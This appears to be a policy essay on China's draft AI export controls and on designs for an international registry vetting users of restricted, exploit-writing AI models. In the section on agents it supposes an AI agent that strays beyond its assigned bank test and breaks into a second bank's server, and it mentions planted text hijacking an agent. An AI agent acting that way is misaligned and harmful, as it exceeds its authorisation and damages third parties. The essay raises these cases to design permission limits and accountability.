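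A model needs to meet only one of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). One is the familiar 10^26 training operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October; the largest were at about a fifth of that. Another is 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached, including Kimi K3. The parameter threshold suits Chinese developers' designs, because they often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task and so need fewer operations to train. But a developer could stay under it by making its next model slightly smaller.

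The third threshold is a place in the world's top ten on a public ranking, which could measure performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. This threshold adjusts as models improve, so officials wouldn't have to keep raising it, as they had to with the one for supercomputers. But rankings often differ, and a developer wouldn't know in advance whether its model would need a licence.

China's proposed AI export controls have broad exemptions. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, the commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Exports connected with open-source development would get automatic licences, so they could go ahead once the exporter had registered them. Shivam (2026) adds in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*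 that the draft excludes access to certain AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

Suppose a bank in Nairobi wants to use a Chinese model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The bank can download the weights freely if the developer has already published them. Otherwise, it can probably still send requests to the developer's own service. Installing an unpublished model on an American cloud company's servers would count as an export and could need a licence. If the Chinese developer owned the overseas servers, it could qualify for an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

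The Chinese draft controls where the technology goes but does not restrict ordinary users. It therefore does not make Chinese providers check who is asking their models for exploits, although the ministry cited AI that writes malicious code as a reason for the controls. The American order of June 2026 took almost the reverse approach and treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export.

The plan's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list is ready, Chinese exporters must register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, naming the recipient, the user and the intended use. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and thinks officials want better data before deciding what to license. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open-source releases. If so, the Chinese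 government would know which model a company had published, but neither it nor the company could name the people who downloaded it.

The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Much will then depend on whether officials grant licences for open-source work automatically. If they begin to refuse them, the strongest Chinese models may stay on their makers' servers, where users need accounts. An international registry could then cover those users too, but only if the Chinese companies and their government agreed to take part.

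## Three designs for an AI end-user registry

Any registry needs someone to check applicants, pay for the checks, hear complaints and remove people who misuse their access. AI companies could do this themselves under common rules. National offices could instead issue licences that other countries recognise, or an international body could confirm approvals without holding applicants' files. The company records already exist in part. The rest is hypothetical, and the table gives one plausible version of each design.

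| | Company records | National licences | Yes-or-no body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each AI company, under common rules | An office in the applicant's country | An accredited local checker |
| Who pays | The AI company, through its prices | Taxpayers or applicants | AI companies, through fees |
| Appeal | A second reviewer, then an ombudsman | A court in the applicant's country | The checker, then an international panel |
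| Removal across companies | Companies warn each other and decide separately | The office cancels the licence | The body's answer changes to no |
| Misuse by an AI agent | The company suspends the agent or the account | The office decides whether it counts against the licence | The checker decides, using the company's report |
| What exists | Company programmes, but no common rules or ombudsman | Similar licences for goods and laboratory staff | Similar queries about drug ingredients |

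Nodira, a hypothetical applicant, is a security researcher at an eight-person firm in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, that tests payment software for local banks. She wants access to a restricted model that can write a working exploit, because banks are slow to fix a flaw unless someone proves it is real.

### Records held by each company

At Anthropic, Nodira's firm would apply once for all its staff. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and places each applicant at the highest level it qualifies for. Anthropic considers the firm's main business, whom it works for and whether anyone can confirm that it is genuine. It also considers the local legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the firm to hand over its access, which Nodira cannot control. For the top level, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation.

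Approval would cover only the firm's own code and systems, so a firm that tests banks' software would need a second approval for that service. The firm must confirm six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off on them. The bank may receive a report or repaired code, but it may not use the model or see its raw output.

Nodira would have to start again at OpenAI, which does not offer Daybreak in every region, and she might get a different result. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher reports that Anthropic verified them instantly but OpenAI turned them down, even though they had passed Persona's identity check. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user says support staff repeatedly told them that appeals were unavailable. Both complaints are unconfirmed, but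 they fit OpenAI's guidance that support staff cannot overrule a failed check.

Common rules could require every company to meet a deadline, give reasons and have a second person reconsider a refusal. If that failed, Nodira could go to an industry-funded ombudsman, as British bank customers can. The rules should also set how long companies keep their logs. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Google keeps them for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. These periods are all far shorter than the two years in BIS's plan for exported supercomputers.

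Lantern, through which companies share signs of child sexual exploitation, is the nearest thing to a system for removing a user from several companies at once. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies belonged to it at the end of 2025. That year they shared 983,602 signals, such as web addresses and digital fingerprints of images, and acted against at least 31,504 accounts. In one case, signals from Meta helped the payments company Block find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales of abuse material.

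A company that receives a Lantern signal must review it before acting. If AI companies copied this, and one of them removed Nodira for attacking a bank without permission, the others would check their own logs before deciding whether to remove her too, which would give her some protection against one company's mistake. But only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it, so she would have to persuade the company that accused her to withdraw the signal. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Lantern's human-rights risks, warned that signals lose context when companies share them, and that a wrongful exclusion does more harm when several platforms repeat it.

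### National licences recognised abroad

With national licences, Nodira would apply to an office in Tashkent. Officials could adapt a method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes for customers of computing providers. The customer declares its line of business and intended work, and the provider compares this with official records, then files a standard form with BIS. An Uzbek office could do the comparison better than a company in California, because its staff can read local tax records and visit the firm. According to the paper, shell companies could still get through.

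Nodira could appeal to an Uzbek court if the office refused her. Neither the office nor the court could make an American company serve her, but if the office approved her, the company would no longer need to repeat the check. The US government would also have to trust the office. If corrupt officials in Tashkent began selling licences, the US could stop recognising any of the office's licences, and Nodira would lose her access along with the people who had paid bribes. The agreement could let her apply through another country's office instead, but dishonest applicants would then look for the most lenient office.

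Removal would be simple as long as AI companies checked the office's live register. American officials would still need the power to suspend an Uzbek licence for a few days, since an attack may begin when the office in Tashkent is closed.

### How China's filing system became an approval system

A licensing office may also demand more than its founders intended. China's algorithm registry is an example, though it lists companies' services rather than their users. Under rules from 2022, companies with recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion had to file basic information within 10 working days of starting the service. Bit Wise infers in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the government at first saw this as simple registration after launch.

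Later rules extended the duty to AI-generated media and chatbots. The 2023 regulation on generative AI did not explicitly change the procedure, but officials began withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains. Companies now give officials test accounts, and if the officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail. This makes it hard to appeal, because a company may spend months in the process without being refused.

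Scholars disagree about whether this is licensing. Sheehan thinks it works much like licensing, while Angela Huyue Zhang, another specialist in Chinese regulation, cites lawyers who have observed that many firms only have to register their security assessments. They may be describing different parts of the system. The original algorithm filing is still largely a formality, but a newer filing for large models open to the public involves repeated testing.

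In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) classify China's whole system as approval before market entry, because a company may not launch a public service without a filing number. They counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Some app stores reject new apps without a number, and Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Large models also go through consultations and tests, for which Pi, Li and Singh found no explicit legal basis. This stricter process covers far fewer services, with a total of 748 by the end of 2025 according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

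Britain's register of algorithms in government has the opposite weakness. Nobody outside the registering body verifies the entries, and the body faces no penalty for neglecting them. Two police forces registered a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse in 2022 and promised to add an impact assessment before using it. Pi and colleagues found that in 2025 the entry still had no assessment and did not mention that the project was on hold.

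An office that licensed AI users would therefore need some power to make people update their entries. The law could limit that power by listing the only permitted grounds for refusal. It could also treat the office's failure to meet a deadline as a refusal, so that Nodira could go to court instead of waiting indefinitely. Secret criteria would undermine both protections. Reddy makes a similar point about Executive Order 14409 in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government's test is classified, so a developer can learn whether the order covers its model only by approaching the government.

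### A body that answers yes or no

An international body could confirm Nodira's approval without seeing her passport. She would give her documents to an accredited checker, such as a national cybersecurity agency or a regional banking association. The checker would keep the file and send the body only a random code, her access level and an expiry date. When she signed up with an AI company, she would use a hardware key to prove the code was hers. The company would then send the code to the body, which would answer yes or no.

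No such body exists. Each query would concern one case, as with the notices governments exchange about drug ingredients. A "no" without a reason could mean that a checker had refused Nodira, that her approval had expired or that she had mistyped the code. Telling the company the reason would reveal more about her, so the body should probably tell only her, and explain how to correct a mistake or appeal.

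It could cut off a user's access at every company within minutes, but a mistake would spread just as fast. Nodira might lose all her tools in the middle of a job because someone had confused her with another person. An emergency suspension should therefore end after a few days unless the checker hears her side and confirms it. If she appealed, an international panel could open her file for that case only.

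Even without her file, the body would know when she worked and whose models she used if companies asked it about her at every login. It could avoid this by publishing a list of cancelled codes for companies to download every hour. A removed user might then keep access for up to an hour, which seems acceptable for routine cancellations but not for an attack in progress. A company that noticed an attack could cut the user off itself.

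The OPCW depends on contributions from a few governments. If fees from AI companies funded the body, it would depend on a few large companies instead, so its rules should stop them from withholding fees when they dislike a decision.

### When an agent uses the account

Nodira will probably give much of her work to an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. Suppose she asks it on Friday evening to test one bank's payment app, and overnight it follows a connection to a second bank's server and breaks in.

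*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that an agent has no independent right to use an account, only the account holder's permission. On this view, the agent doesn't need its own place in the registry, and Nodira has to answer for what it does. OpenAI's contract for organisations with trusted access is similarly strict. If any use of a customer's approved credentials breaks the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs from the resulting third-party claims, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A claim that a large bank could survive might put an eight-person firm out of business.

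Nodira could reduce the risk by giving the agent narrower permissions than her own. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents carry proof of who authorised them and under what conditions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a version in which a digital credential links the agent to its human owner, lists its permissions and expires at a set time, unless the owner revokes it sooner. Nodira's credential might allow the agent to test only the first bank's app, from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday. Software that checked the agent's destination against the credential could have blocked the connection to the second bank.

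Signed credentials would also help investigators. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains how investigators could use them to trace an action back through a chain of permissions to the person or company responsible. But the credentials would only show who authorised the agent, not who was at fault. Nodira may have written a careless instruction, or someone may have planted text that hijacked the agent. The AI company should stop the agent at once, but suspend Nodira only if she can't explain what happened or has ignored an earlier warning.

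None of this works if someone else can easily copy her credentials. Programs often log in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic has told users at its Defense Access level to stop using these keys by 15 December 2026. Until then, each key expires after seven days.

### The cost of mistakes in a large registry

Suppose a million people apply to a registry and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that vetting stops 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the others. The table compares this registry with a narrow tier that covers one dangerous capability and has 10,000 applicants, 10 of whom are malicious.

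| | Large registry | Narrow tier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants refused | 90 | 9 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate applicants refused | 9,999 | About 100 |
| Legitimate refusals per malicious one | 111 | 11 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the people the large registry refuses are malicious (90 of 10,089), compared with about 8 percent in the narrow tier (9 of 109).

The vetting is equally accurate in both cases. The narrow tier does better because a larger share of its applicants are malicious, 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. This assumption is plausible, since an attacker has more reason to apply for a tool that writes exploits than for one that drafts emails. But if only one of its 10,000 applicants were malicious, the narrow tier would again refuse about 111 legitimate applicants for each malicious one.

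A narrow tier also leaves time to correct mistakes. If a second review takes four hours, one person can review 109 refusals in about 11 weeks, but would need nearly 20 years to review 10,089. Suppose the reviewer clears nine in ten legitimate applicants and mistakenly clears one in ten malicious ones. After review, the narrow tier would still refuse about 10 legitimate applicants and 8 malicious ones, which is much easier to defend.

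Real vetting may well be less accurate than this. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example, with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees. A lie detector sensitive enough to catch eight spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. A less sensitive setting would flag only 39 loyal employees but miss eight of the spies. Both results assume a more accurate test than the evidence supported.

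Vetting involves the same trade-off, although these figures don't apply to it because a passport like Nodira's is better evidence than a polygraph reading. The National Research Council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph test, if they used the test at all, only as a reason to investigate further. Similarly, if Nodira's application failed an automatic check, someone could phone one of her firm's bank clients. Some malicious applicants would still pass, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

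### Privacy, small firms, politics and poorer countries

Hackers would want a registry's identity documents, much as they want the OPCW's files, so each extra copy of Nodira's passport would add to the risk. If she used five AI companies, each of them or its contractor might hold a copy. With the yes-or-no body, only her checker would hold one, and it could delete the image after recording the result. National licences are the worst for privacy in one respect, because they would give her own government a list of residents with strong hacking tools. A narrow registry would at least leave out most AI users. The law should fix its scope, though a later government could still widen it, as China's did.

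Large firms have an advantage because they already employ people to fill in forms. Nodira might have to do the paperwork herself in the evenings, and repeat it for each AI company. A shared approval would remove most of the repetition. Small firms would still face unlimited liability, so common rules might cap what they owe for an honest mistake or let them buy insurance.

Political favouritism is harder to prevent. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) asks whether officials would have reacted to a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as they did to the one in Anthropic's Fable 5, given Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Officials who approve users could similarly favour friends. According to okhodjaev, in *The Access List*, only about 20 vetted organisations got access to OpenAI's June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6, under unpublished criteria and with no route of appeal. Published criteria, written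 reasons and court review would make favouritism easier to challenge. Having several independent checkers would also prevent any one of them from excluding Nodira. But no registry could stop the US government from ordering an American company to cut her off.

People in poorer countries may not get as far as an appeal. Uzbekistan might have no suitable office, and an AI company might decide the market was too small to justify learning how to check firms there. Richer governments could pay for regional checkers, or an established organisation abroad could vouch for Nodira. Clear rules would help even if they were unequal. okhodjaev, who writes about Central Asia's dependence on foreign AI, argues that a published framework gives a country something to argue with, which case-by-case discretion does not.

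### Checks, licences and private certificates

Some proposals stop at KYC checks. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to run these checks, partly to give the government a better view of frontier AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and suggests tying them to licences, so that only approved users could train the largest models. For Nodira, a KYC check alone would be quicker, because no official would have to approve her. But it would mainly establish who she was, and someone would still have to decide whether a person with her job should have a model that writes exploits.

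Sexton wants compulsory vetting of the models themselves before release, as for cars and medicines. Either the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or private auditors licensed by the government could do it. CAISI has a budget of $15 million and would need at least $100 million. Sexton admits that government agencies can take years to decide, and that auditors might become rubber stamps if AI companies pay them. The proposal would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to new models, so although it is not a user registry, someone would have to keep a list of those defenders.

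Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, objects that officials who can block a company's revenue can also demand political concessions. Loesel cites China's registry as a warning and would keep CAISI's testing voluntary. The danger is real, but it exists even without a licensing law. A month after the article, the Commerce Department used existing export law to cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models, with fewer procedural protections than a good licensing law would provide.

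Another option is to let AI companies choose their own customers and make the companies pay for any harm those customers cause. This gives the companies a strong reason to be careful, but it might make them too careful. If Nodira attacked a bank, her firm could not pay for the damage, so the bank would probably sue the AI company. Expecting this, the company might refuse small foreign firms altogether.

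*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a compromise between regulation and lawsuits. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Ball expects competing bodies to try different methods, and includes measures to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

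Ball's proposal concerns developers, but a similar bargain could work for users. A private certifier would vet Nodira, and the certificate would protect an AI company that relied on it if she later misused the model. The company would then have less reason to turn her away, but also less reason to monitor her once she had access. It should therefore lose the protection if it ignores clear signs of misuse in its logs.
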